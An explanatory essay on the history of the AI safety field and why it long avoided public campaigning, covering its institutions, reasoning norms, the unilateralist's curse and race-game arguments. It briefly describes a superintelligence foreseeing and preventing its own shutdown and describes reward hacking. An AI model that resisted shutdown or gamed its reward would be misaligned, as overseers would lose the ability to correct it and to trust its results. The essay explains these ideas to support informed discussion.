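# Why AI Safety Long Avoided Public Mobilization, and What Changed After 2023

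## The AI safety field before 2023 and its routes to influence

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) through technical research and policy. The field began in the early 2000s with a handful of writers and philosophers. By 2022 it had research institutes, committed donors and teams inside the leading AI companies. Its members wrote papers, advised executives and briefed officials, but they seldom tried to organize the public, even though many thought the technology could cause human extinction. That began to change in 2023, and people in the field still disagree about whether the earlier restraint was a mistake or a sound choice for its time.

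### The worry behind the field

Engineers train modern AI systems on large amounts of data rather than programming their behaviour line by line, and they cannot yet predict with confidence what a trained system will pursue in situations its training did not cover. The alignment problem is how to get a system to reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. If a weak system fails to do so, its owners can switch it off and try again. They might not be able to do this with a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, because it could foresee the shutdown and prevent it.

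Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the best-known illustration of this worry in 2003. He imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and that ends up turning everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

AI safety is commonly defined by catastrophic harm from future systems. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) criticizes that definition and argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic and lesser risks. In practice, however, people who work on harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and mistaken arrests, usually call their work AI ethics, and they have often been at odds with the AI safety community. Most public campaigning about AI before 2023 came from the ethics community, technology workers or the disarmament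 movement.

### From one institute to company safety teams

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the oldest organization in the field, with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. They aimed to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. After examining this assumption, Yudkowsky decided he had been completely wrong, and the institute turned to alignment around 2003. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounts this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024).

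From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI worked mostly on building communities. One was the rationalist community, a network devoted to better reasoning that grew up around the forum LessWrong and worried about AI early. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. The institute concentrated on mathematical theory from 2013 and on a more engineering-heavy programme from 2017. At the end of 2020, its leaders judged that the later programme had largely failed. Before 2023, MIRI directed its outreach mostly at people who might do technical work themselves.

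Universities took up the subject slowly. Bostrom had directed the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford since 2005. In 2012 the astrophysicist Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2019) lists AI as the centre's main topic in its timeline. The computer scientist Stuart Russell founded a centre for alignment research at Berkeley in 2016.

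*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published the same year, gave engineers something to work on. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) treats that paper as the step from philosophical concerns to a technical agenda. Its five problems included reward hacking, where a system earns a high score by a trick instead of doing the task, and scalable oversight, the difficulty of supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check. But David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics wrote the field off as "very fringe".

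The field's money and staff increasingly came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and estimates of impact to decide how to do the most good. Its early causes were malaria nets and deworming, and AI later rose to the top of its list. *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) examines four activities that sustain the combined community of effective altruists, rationalists and researchers: web forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. All four are good ways to find talented individuals and direct them toward useful work, but they don't ask those individuals to recruit large numbers of the public. The typical recruit in the paper's account is a computer science student who joins a reading group, worries about the future and takes a job at a technology company.

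The jobs were often at frontier companies, the firms that build the most capable AI models, and people worried about AI had helped to start several of them. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligence. When OpenAI's founders announced their organization in 2015, they warned how much damage human-level AI could do in the wrong form. A group of OpenAI's safety researchers later left to start Anthropic, which they billed as a more safety-conscious company. By August 2022, two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI. That month, the blogger Scott Alexander recounted this history in *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, and wrote that it was as if Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to one community and went to the same parties. He added that most of a $580 million investment in Anthropic had come from rationalists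 and effective altruists.

All of this involved very few people. In a LessWrong discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a researcher who had been at FHI recalled an early attempt there to develop and test sound public messages about existential risk. It failed for lack of staff. FHI had dozens of such topics, each of which deserved a whole organization in this researcher's view but got perhaps a fifth of one junior person's time. Another participant, who had spent about a year and a half in Washington, knew 10 to 20 people well who worked mainly on AI policy and had met perhaps 100 more, most of them active since before 2022. One person's acquaintances are a rough measure, but they suggest that the network was small.

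### Inside strategy, outside strategy and public mobilization

Political scientists divide efforts to influence policy into inside and outside lobbying. Tresch's *Outside Lobbying* defines inside lobbying as influencing policymakers through direct contact, for example on advisory boards, in consultations or in personal meetings. Outside lobbying influences them indirectly, by mobilizing public opinion. Wolton's *Lobbying, inside and out* makes nearly the same distinction, counting money and information for decision-makers as inside lobbying, and grassroots campaigns and advertising to voters as outside lobbying.

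Both definitions are about influencing governments, but companies make many of the decisions that matter in AI, so the terms need to cover companies too. An inside strategy seeks change through jobs, advice and relationships within companies and governments. An outside strategy puts public pressure on them. Public mobilization is one form of outside strategy that organizes ordinary people to act together by protesting, petitioning, contacting lawmakers or voting. A newspaper exposé, by contrast, can embarrass a company without mobilizing anyone. Advocacy can be part of either strategy, since it means any direct attempt to win support for a policy, whether from a minister or from the public.

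Specific activities range between the two ends. A safety job at a frontier company is at the inside end. The employee can change a decision before anyone outside the company hears of it, but needs the employer's trust. Briefing officials comes next, because the adviser is independent but needs an invitation. Jason Matheny, for example, co-chaired the task force that wrote the US government's 2016 strategic plan for AI and then founded a think tank in Washington.

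An open letter falls near the middle, though its exact place depends on who signs and what they want. Eminent scientists who publicly ask for research money are still close to inside work, while employees who threaten their own firm's business are further out. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and within months Google announced that it would not renew the contract. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) attributes successes of this kind largely to bargaining power, since skilled AI workers were scarce and companies badly needed to keep them. Ordinary citizens do not have that leverage.

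Lawful street protest is further out still. Participants need no position or expertise, and their influence depends on numbers, attention or both. Some protests rely on personal sacrifice instead of numbers. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) includes the case of the activist Guido Reichstadter, who went on hunger strike to demand that Anthropic pause its work. Civil disobedience, at the far end, means openly breaking a law without violence, for instance by blocking a road, and accepting arrest as part of the message. Alys Key reported in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) that most AI groups still avoided breaking the law.

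Movements can work at several points between insider and outsider tactics at once, but the people at each end tend to irritate one another. Insiders see disruption as a threat to their painstaking efforts, according to *Develop an inside-outside strategy* in the activist handbook Beautiful Trouble. Outsiders find insiders slow and too ready to compromise.

### What the field neglected

Some AI safety work before 2023 was aimed at the public. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) was a popular success, and Toby Ord, also at FHI, published *The Precipice*, on existential risks in general, in 2020. Rob Miles had been explaining alignment on YouTube since 2017, and Kelsey Piper had been writing about it for the news site Vox since 2018. In 2022 a group of researchers ran a prize competition for short arguments about AI risk. One of the organizers later said that nearly all the entries were poor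 and that the group had never meant to use the contest for direct outreach.

The most visible effort was an open letter of January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run nonprofit founded the year before to reduce existential risks, had gathered researchers and executives in Puerto Rico at the start of that month. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) dates the letter to 11 January and lists all three founders of DeepMind among the first signatories. Thousands more people signed later. The text, which the institute published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), calls for more research on making AI robust and beneficial, on the principle that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not call for restraint, so a company could sign it without changing its plans. Four days after the letter, Elon Musk announced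 a gift of $10 million for research grants, as the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted at the time.

That campaign is the best example of public mobilization against AI before 2023. It wanted a treaty to ban weapons that select and attack targets without human control. Human Rights Watch (2013) was its first coordinator, and its members included groups that had already helped win bans on landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers and that brought their methods with them. About 65 campaigners from 30 organizations met in London in April 2013, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Campaign launch in London*, and that week they staged a stunt with a "friendly" robot in Parliament Square and briefed parliamentarians. By 2020 the campaign was working with more than 165 organizations in 65 countries, and Amnesty International UK's *Stop Killer Robots Activism Toolkit* (2020)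 showed supporters how to join in. Governments had agreed within months of the launch to discuss such weapons at the United Nations, but by 2020 no ban had followed.

Many AI researchers joined, but for a limited purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) has more than 34,000 signatures. Its signatories opposed one use of AI and praised the rest. One reason they gave was that AI weapons might set off "a major public backlash against AI" and so deprive society of the technology's benefits. People who wanted to prevent such a backlash were unlikely to mobilize the public against AI research.

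Other campaigns were narrower still, such as those that won bans on facial recognition in San Francisco and other cities. Social Change Lab, a research group on social movements, wrote in Waging Nonviolence (2025) that these campaigns were scattered, local and aimed at specific harms, and that they never combined into anything like the climate movement.

Before 2023, then, there was hardly any effort to organize ordinary people to slow or stop the development of general AI. Even the goal was unfamiliar. Katja Grace, who had long worked on AI risk, argued for it at the end of 2022 in AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, and she spent much of the essay on why people in the field would not consider the idea. A few months earlier, Alexander had reported that readers' most common question on the subject was why the movement was not more hostile to AI companies or agitating for regulation.

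Some participants in the 2023 LessWrong discussion thought the complaint unfair. They pointed out that the field was tiny and that for 15 years the average person had cared far more about the economy and health care than about superintelligence. One argued that two decades of quiet groundwork were the reason politicians took the subject seriously once the public noticed it. These are fair points about what a campaign could have achieved in 2015, but they explain less well why so few people planned for a time when the public would be listening.

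Four causes recur in accounts of the field's reluctance to campaign. Rationalists valued careful, open-minded argument and distrusted the slogans and group loyalties of politics. Many people in the field feared that publicity would attract more money and talent to building advanced AI, or that a slowdown would give the lead to less careful developers. The field worked through companies and officials, and a public fight would have put that access at risk. Its money came from a small group of donors, who had their own reasons, some of them legal, to favor research over campaigns.

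## Norms of reasoning that discouraged campaigning

The people who built the AI safety field tried to hold themselves to strict standards of argument, and political campaigning seemed to fall short of them. The standards for how to think came from the rationalist community, and those for choosing what to work on came from effective altruism.

### Politics as a threat to clear thinking

The rationalists' best-known warning about politics is Yudkowsky's short 2007 essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer*. Yudkowsky wrote that in the small groups where humans evolved, being on the wrong side of a political argument could get a person killed. He argued that people who have picked a side therefore treat arguments as soldiers, defending every one that favours their side and attacking every one that helps the enemy. In his view, even scientists who weigh evidence fairly at work can stop doing so as soon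 as an issue has party positions.

Yudkowsky's example is a standard AI problem in automated reasoning: if all Quakers are pacifists, no Republicans are pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican, is Nixon a pacifist? He complained that the example distracted students from the logic and made Republicans feel unwelcome in the field. He suggested that a teacher who really needs a political example use Louis XVI.

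This is fairly narrow advice about teaching and discussion. Yudkowsky wrote that he was not telling readers to be apolitical, and called politics an important domain to which people should "individually apply our rationality". He did not discuss how careful reasoners might act together in politics. The title also spread more widely than the advice. By January 2012 a LessWrong member had written a post called "'Politics is the mind-killer' is the mind-killer", and in 2022 another asked whether anyone could write about abortion policy there without getting many downvotes.

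Campaigning requires much of what the essay warns against. Campaign members have to take a side, avoid contradicting their allies in public, and repeat one message even when the evidence shifts a little. This was a serious drawback for people who thought their main asset was clear judgment about an unprecedented technology. But the essay argues from a story about evolution and offers no data on how much worse people reason once they join a campaign. The field also could not really stay out of politics, because a machine built to act on humanity's wishes would need some way to weigh one person's values against another's, which is a political question.

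### Hedges, numbers and proof

Rationalists and effective altruists like to state beliefs as probabilities. They use "p(doom)" for a person's estimate of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe. The habit has spread well beyond them. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) recalls that Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone in the room at one of his AI forums for their p(doom).

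Probabilities are easier than slogans to revise slightly, and people can later check a set of them against events, but "about 10%, with wide uncertainty" is hard to put on a placard. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* notes that even recent protests against superintelligence have centred on hedged demands. The length of AI safety writing is a related problem. One subscriber counted nine AI safety emails in a week, averaging 2,699 words.

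Someone who hedges by putting the chance of extinction at 10% still has an excellent reason to act. The bigger obstacle was that effective altruists wanted evidence that a given action works. Researchers could test malaria nets and deworming by giving them to some villages and not others and comparing the results, but they couldn't do the same with protest movements and countries. Advocates could point to past movements that succeeded, but a sceptic could reply that people forget the ones that failed.

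The lack of trials is a good reason not to assume that campaigns work, but it is a weaker reason to prefer alignment research, which had not been tested in trials either.

### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Effective altruists compare causes by asking how large a problem is, how much of it extra effort would solve, and how few resources it already gets. They call these scale, tractability and neglectedness. In the more formal version, the three multiply together to give the good done by an extra dollar:

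- Scale is the good done per percentage point of the problem solved.
- Tractability is the percentage points solved per 1% increase in the resources devoted to it.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources that one extra dollar buys.

The intermediate units cancel, leaving good done per dollar. A dollar does more good on a neglected problem because less is spent there, so each dollar is a larger share of the total.

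Effective altruists took up AI risk largely because it scored very high on scale and neglectedness. Public campaigning about AI risk was even more neglected than research, so the case against campaigning rested on tractability, which people had to guess. Before 2023 a low guess was reasonable because the public cared so little about superintelligence.

However, the test can undervalue campaigns. It measures what the next dollar or volunteer would achieve, and a campaign may achieve almost nothing until it is big enough for politicians to notice. Someone who judges each early contribution separately will reject them all. Controversy also lowers the tractability score, because opponents push back, so effective altruists tended to avoid anything that looked partisan.

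### An invented estimate

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on one guess. A donor can pay for a research grant or for a public campaign, at the same cost. The grant has a 1% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The campaign has a 2% chance of achieving the same cut, but it also has a chance *q* of causing a backlash that raises the risk by 0.1 points. The expected reductions are:

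- Grant: 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 points
- Campaign: (0.02 − *q*) × 0.1 points

With no chance of backlash, the campaign is worth twice as much as the grant. If the chance of backlash is *q*, the campaign is worth more only while 0.02 − *q* is greater than 0.01, so *q* must be below 1%. At a *q* of 0.5%, the campaign is worth 1.5 times as much as the grant, and at 1.5% it is worth half as much. Before 2023, there was no record of such campaigns from which anyone could tell whether *q* was 0.5% or 1.5%. A donor who already believed that politics makes people stupid would probably have chosen the higher number, and a conclusion that came from the donor's temperament would then have looked like the result of a calculation.

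The calculation also includes the harm the campaign might do but omits any harm from the research. Safety research can backfire too, for instance if a method for making AI systems more obedient also makes them more profitable and so speeds up their development. Let *r* be the chance that the grant raises the risk by 0.1 points. The grant is then worth (0.01 − *r*) × 0.1 points, and the campaign is worth more than the grant whenever *q* is below 0.01 + *r*.

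| Chance that the research does harm (*r*) | Expected cut in risk from the grant | Campaign beats the grant if *q* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.001 points | 1% |
| 0.5% | 0.0005 points | 1.5% |
| 1% | none | 2% |
| 2% | −0.001 points (risk rises) | 3% |

In the bottom row, if *q* is between 2% and 3%, the campaign is better than the grant but still harmful, so the donor should keep the money.

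### A close-knit field

Guesses like these improve when people with different experience challenge them, and the field had few such people. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, began studying the community in 2022 with four colleagues at Princeton. In the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, she says they started from the FTX Future Fund, the charity of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, and looked at who did AI safety work. They wanted to know how the community sustains itself, including through its forums and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the study as an ethnography, which is better suited to showing how a group works than how many of its members hold a view.

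The resulting paper, *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, appeared in the journal First Monday. It calls the field an "epistemic community", one with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Ahmed told Overthink that members came mostly from computer science, engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics. They read the same few books, posted research on forums without peer review, and built on one another's work very quickly. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* draws on the study to describe a field with close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation, and a risk that everyone ends up thinking alike.

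Ahmed, a critic of the field, spoke of its "manufactured urgency" in the interview with Hendrix and wanted policymakers to spend their time on more tractable problems. The paper appeared in a special issue on AI and power whose contributors reviewed one another's work, so it may not have had a hostile reviewer. Although it did not set out to explain the lack of campaigns, it helps explain how a shared guess about backlash could go unchallenged for years. Ahmed's list of disciplines includes neither political science nor anything that suggests experience of organizing.

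Safety researchers outside universities gave low priority to reaching even other AI researchers, so they were unlikely to campaign to the public. David Krueger asked them why they did not publish in the usual machine learning venues, and Transformer lists the answers he reported in 2023: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they did not know how to write such papers, and they were too busy and did not want to.

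### What 17 experts called mistakes

Some insiders had similar complaints. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. One question was whether the community had made any big mistakes or was still making them.

The most common complaint, made by nine of the 17, was that the field relied too much on theoretical arguments, especially those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, said people underestimated how easily a long chain of abstract reasoning can fail. If an argument has ten independent steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all ten are right is about 35%. Evan Hubinger defended the older work, saying there had been no highly capable general models to experiment on.

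This complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that high standards of evidence kept the field from campaigning. If the nine were right, the field applied those standards unevenly, accepting long, untested arguments about how superintelligence would behave while asking for firmer evidence that protests work.

Eight of the experts thought the field was too insular. Two of them regretted its quarrel with AI ethics. Adam Gleave, who founded the research nonprofit FAR.AI, pointed out that both sides mostly want the same things, such as more testing and independent audits. Others wanted more contact with universities, more respect for social science or less jargon. Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the protest group PauseAI, suspected that the insularity was deliberate and that rationalists preferred to work with people who thought like them.

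Only three said that the field had underestimated what it could achieve by winning over the public and getting policy passed. Jamie Bernardi blamed a mistrust of governments among rationalists, too little faith that people can solve coordination problems, and a dislike of consensus views. Elmore thought motivated reasoning had led people to conclude that the best way to save the world was the work they already found fun. Both Elmore and Richard Ngo thought the field was too concerned with what each individual could achieve and not enough with helping society deal with the problem collectively.

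Three out of 17 is not many, but the interviews did not cover every topic with every person, so the others did not necessarily disagree. Just as many volunteered that calling for a pause in AI development was a mistake. The sample was also informal. In a LessWrong discussion of the survey, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, one critic objected that the interviewees were mostly close to Open Philanthropy, a leading funder of the field now called Coefficient Giving. A different group of interviewees might have shown more support for campaigning.

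The interviews suggest that the *r* in the invented estimate deserved more attention than it got. Five of the experts thought the existence of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind was probably bad for the world, and concern about safety had helped to start all three. Gleave said the community's record "quite possibly has been harmful for the world". Some people did consider how research could backfire, but they usually responded by publishing less and seldom asked whether a campaign would be a better choice. Researchers at MIRI and elsewhere, for example, kept results secret partly for fear of helping AI developers, and Ajeya Cotra criticized them for the secrecy.

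A commenter on another LessWrong post about the survey, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, suggested that the technical focus had been "rational and correct at the time". The commenter estimated that early rationalists were nerds with political aptitude perhaps 1.5 standard deviations below average, who would probably have failed at policy or made things worse. People with more political skill joined later, and that may have been the right time to start policy work. The argument is plausible, but it is strongest as a reason to recruit such people sooner.

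### Why animals were different

Norms of reasoning cannot be the whole explanation, because effective altruists with similar norms funded pressure campaigns for farm animals. They supported the Humane League, which presses food companies to treat animals better, partly through protests. They also count two successful ballot measures, Question 3 in Massachusetts and Proposition 12 in California, among their movement's larger achievements. A technical background does not rule out activism either. Belfield cites AI researchers' boycott of a closed-access journal and the renaming of their leading conference as NeurIPS.

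Animal campaigns met effective altruists' standards far better than an AI campaign would have. When a company promises to stop buying eggs from caged hens, a donor can estimate how many hens are involved and check later whether the company kept its word. If an AI campaign cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9%, nobody could detect the difference. Animal campaigns also had a simpler demand, because everyone knows what a cage is. Before 2023, the AI safety field had not agreed on what the public should ask AI companies to do.

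Effective altruists had also joined an existing animal movement. They could concentrate on corporate campaigns and ballot measures, which other activists had neglected, and leave the most confrontational tactics to groups like Direct Action Everywhere, whose members have entered farms at night, filmed the conditions and taken animals out. Different groups could even work on the same company at once. The Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternatives to meat, welcomed the meat producer Tyson Foods' investment in a cultivated-meat startup while the Humane League was campaigning against Tyson. AI had no such movement, so effective altruists would have had to start one and probably supply the first protesters themselves.

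Many did not want to be those protesters. One LessWrong commenter on the survey wrote that PauseAI's demonstrations produced the same cringe as vegans walking into McDonald's covered in blood. A PauseAI member replied that the group had only worn T-shirts, handed out leaflets, held signs, given speeches and chanted, and that pausing AI was a much more popular idea than veganism. Elmore, who worked on animal welfare before AI, met a politer form of this distaste in 2023, when several people said they would rather have "a Humane League for AI". They meant corporate campaigns instead of public advocacy, but they seem to have forgotten that the Humane League also holds protests.

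Campaigning also seemed riskier in AI safety than in animal advocacy. If a campaign for hens fails, most of the hens are no worse off, but many in AI safety thought a badly judged campaign could bring the catastrophe closer. Elmore also kept hearing that uncooperative AI campaigners would make companies and officials wary of everyone who worked on safety. Animal advocates rarely had this fear about their own movement, even though some of them broke into farms.

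## Fears that publicity or a slowdown would make the danger worse

Some people expected a public campaign to backfire. They feared that warnings about AI would attract people to build it, or that one overconfident activist would do irreversible damage. Others thought that slowing AI would be harmful however it came about. People often used an argument against involving the public or against slowing AI as a reason to reject both, but the two aims are separate. A few chief executives could slow AI without any campaign, and a campaign could ask only for more safety research.

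### Publicity as a spur to the race

Anyone who warns that AI could destroy humanity also tells people that it could become extremely powerful. Most people who believe the warning will be alarmed, but a few with the money to hire engineers may decide to build the technology, because they want the power or don't trust whoever else would have it.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is the natural test case for the fear that publicity would make the danger worse. Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, praised it on his blog in February 2015. Later that year, the two founded OpenAI with several others.

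Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, Musk said the company essentially came out of a discussion with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above AI's (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He added that Google had all the money, computers and talent at the time. Musk and Altman spent weeks discussing their fears about AI before they founded the company, according to Fortune (2026). Musk had an interest in stressing these motives, because he was accusing OpenAI of betraying them. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he wanted to help xAI, the competitor he launched in 2023, PBS reported.

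However, Altman's words from 2015 fit Musk's account. That May, he wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first. In 2023 he tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up human-level AI and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was needling a critic, so the tweet is weak evidence on its own.

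These statements support the fear that warnings can create new competitors, though none shows that Bostrom's book was decisive. The founders came to fear AI in Google's hands and believed that nobody could stop it. They do not seem to have learned from the warnings that AI would be lucrative. They were also rich or well connected. An ordinary person frightened by AI cannot start a frontier company, so the field's habit of seeking out talented and wealthy individuals probably carried more of this risk than handing out leaflets to the public would have.

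The fear is also much less warranted now, because investors already know about AI's potential. Scott Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that by late 2025 companies like Google and Microsoft were spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and Mark Zuckerberg had offered individual researchers as much as $1 billion. Governments may be an exception. Alexander thought that China's leaders tolerated being a year or two behind because they did not really believe in superintelligence. If a warning convinced them, they might try to catch up faster.

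### The unilateralist's curse

Publicity is hard to take back, and one person can create it. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed situations in which any member of a group can act alone and everyone has to live with the result. If the members disagree about whether the action is a good idea, the one most in favour decides for all of them. For example, many people could have imported rabbits to Australia and had not, but in 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two, partly for hunting, and the whole country had to live with the result.

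The mathematics is short. Suppose an action has a true value *V*, which is negative, and each of *N* well-meaning people estimates that value with a random error. Let *F*(*x*) be the chance that the error is below *x*. Each person acts if their estimate is above zero, so the chance that at least one of them acts is:

1 − *F*(−*V*)^*N*

If *V* is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, one person acts wrongly 16% of the time. The chance that at least one person does so is 29% with two people, about 50% with four and 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high.

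Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would act alone less often, by just enough to cancel the effect. They can share their evidence before deciding. They can also require a higher estimated value before acting. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54, and each of four only if they estimate it at more than 1. A third option is to take a majority vote and follow it regardless of their private views.

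The paper's examples come from fields like nuclear physics and biotechnology, but its principle is easy to apply to AI campaigns. Any member of the field could have gone to the newspapers or organized a march. Under that principle, they should have held back if most of their colleagues thought it unwise.

The principle applies at least as well to building AI. Several companies can each develop a dangerous system, and the one most confident of its safety will go first. The principle also gives less support to silence than it seems to. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the problem reverses when any one person can block an action, because the most pessimistic person then decides. A field that campaigns only when nobody objects has this reverse problem. Bostrom and colleagues also consider giving a vote to everyone an action affects, which would include the public if the danger is human extinction.

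They also admitted that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity, though they suggested that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the rest. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. A reply called *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises their admission.

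The curse is a good reason to consult others before doing something irreversible. It cannot show that campaigning was a bad idea, because the 50% figure rests on the assumption that the action is harmful. If the action is good, it helps that many people can take it.

### Why slowing AI was close to taboo

Alexander set out the case for hostility to AI companies in an August 2022 post, which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) also carried. In this argument, if unaligned AI could end the world and nobody knows how to align it, delaying it may be the best hope. People could at least "glare a little" at friends who take jobs advancing AI, or push for regulation. Alexander noted that EU restrictions on genetically modified crops and US restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped those industries. He ruled out violence and lawbreaking.

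He then gave three reasons why most of the field held back. The main one was that a slowdown would delay the most careful developers and let others overtake them. He asked whether readers would prefer OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048. An agreement with China would solve this, but it sounded extremely hard to reach. When policy experts asked him whether it was harder than alignment, he conceded the point. The last reason was that people at the companies were friends of the field, and their goodwill helped keep safety on the agenda.

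Yudkowsky was gloomier. He wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook would destroy the world perhaps a year later.

In her December 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace complained that people had hardly thought about a slowdown at all, and she agreed with another writer that the subject had been under a "quasi-taboo". She suspected that some people avoided it for less respectable reasons than those above. Some loved technology and hated to sound like Luddites, some enjoyed the research, and some hoped that AI would arrive in time to save them from ageing. She also suspected that others dropped the subject because the phrase "slow down AI" made them think of terrorism.

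The taboo has since disappeared. In 2026, after a string of incidents including a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* called a pause or slowdown pretty likely. Its writer, a pause advocate, had nevertheless become warier of one.

### Grace's reply

Grace first objected to a double standard. People in the field had spent a decade and a half trying to design a superintelligence that would be safe for everyone, and its enormous difficulty made them work harder, yet they rejected proposals to slow AI down because that would be difficult. She did not think that coordinating people was obviously the harder task. Her argument has held up well, and it doesn't depend on optimism about politics, only on having the same patience with both problems.

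She also argued that valuable technologies don't always arrive as fast as they can. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with very different cultures have barely pursued human cloning, without any explicit agreement among them. In 1974 American microbiologists stopped work on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety rules, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following February. Technologies can also be delayed when nobody objects to them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

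These cases show that societies can give up large benefits out of caution. They are weaker evidence about AI, because governments did not expect a strep vaccine to decide a war. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison but harder to interpret. In a 2023 debate that Alexander reviewed in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, Gerald Monroe pointed out that many countries had built them, and David Manheim replied that treaties had kept the number down. After the debate, Manheim thought a full moratorium would be harder than he had argued.

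Grace also argued that AI can be slowed by ordinary means, without sabotage or a world government. Researchers can decline jobs and persuade colleagues to do the same. Funders can move money to safer kinds of AI, laboratories can share fewer results, and governments can limit the supply of chips. Coordination doesn't always require a treaty, either. Hardly anyone eats sand, because nobody wants to, and hardly anyone wears Victorian dress in the street, because it would look odd. If enough people concluded that a kind of AI would kill them, many would avoid building it for similarly simple reasons. This applies to people who are convinced of the danger, but Alexander worried about the race because some developers were not.

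### When racing makes sense

Grace tested the race argument with a simple game. Two sides each own ten units of wealth, and building AI costs one unit. If only one side builds, it takes everything the other has. In this basic version, each side should build, whatever the other does.

She then added a chance that building destroys everything, so that both sides lose their ten units. At 50%, a side that builds alone can expect to lose one unit, while it loses nothing if neither side builds. If the other side is already building, it can expect to lose six units by joining in and ten by staying out. The best choice is therefore to do what the other side does. Working through the same payoffs for other probabilities gives two thresholds:

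| Chance that building destroys everything | Best choice if the other side holds back | Best choice if the other side builds |
|---|---|---|
| Below 45% | Build | Build |
| 45% to 90% | Hold back | Build |
| Above 90% | Hold back | Hold back |

These figures treat extinction as no worse than defeat, since each counts as a loss of ten units. If extinction counts as a loss of 100 units instead, the lower threshold falls from 45% to about 8%, close to the 5–10% chance of extinction that Grace reported as the median answer in a survey of AI researchers. The upper threshold stays at 90%, because a side that holds back while the other builds still faces the same risk of extinction. In the wide range between these thresholds, both sides would be better off holding back, but each needs to be sure that the other will.

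The disagreement therefore depends partly on how bad it would be to lose. Someone who thinks a Chinese victory would be nearly as bad as extinction will be willing to race at a much higher risk. Grace doubted that foreign values would lead to a much worse future if the AI itself was safe, but some of her friends feared that a rival would lock in bad values. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, Alexander argued that no country won lasting dominance from electricity. There is little to win if AI is an ordinary technology, and an AI powerful enough to be worth racing for may also be powerful enough to kill whoever wins.

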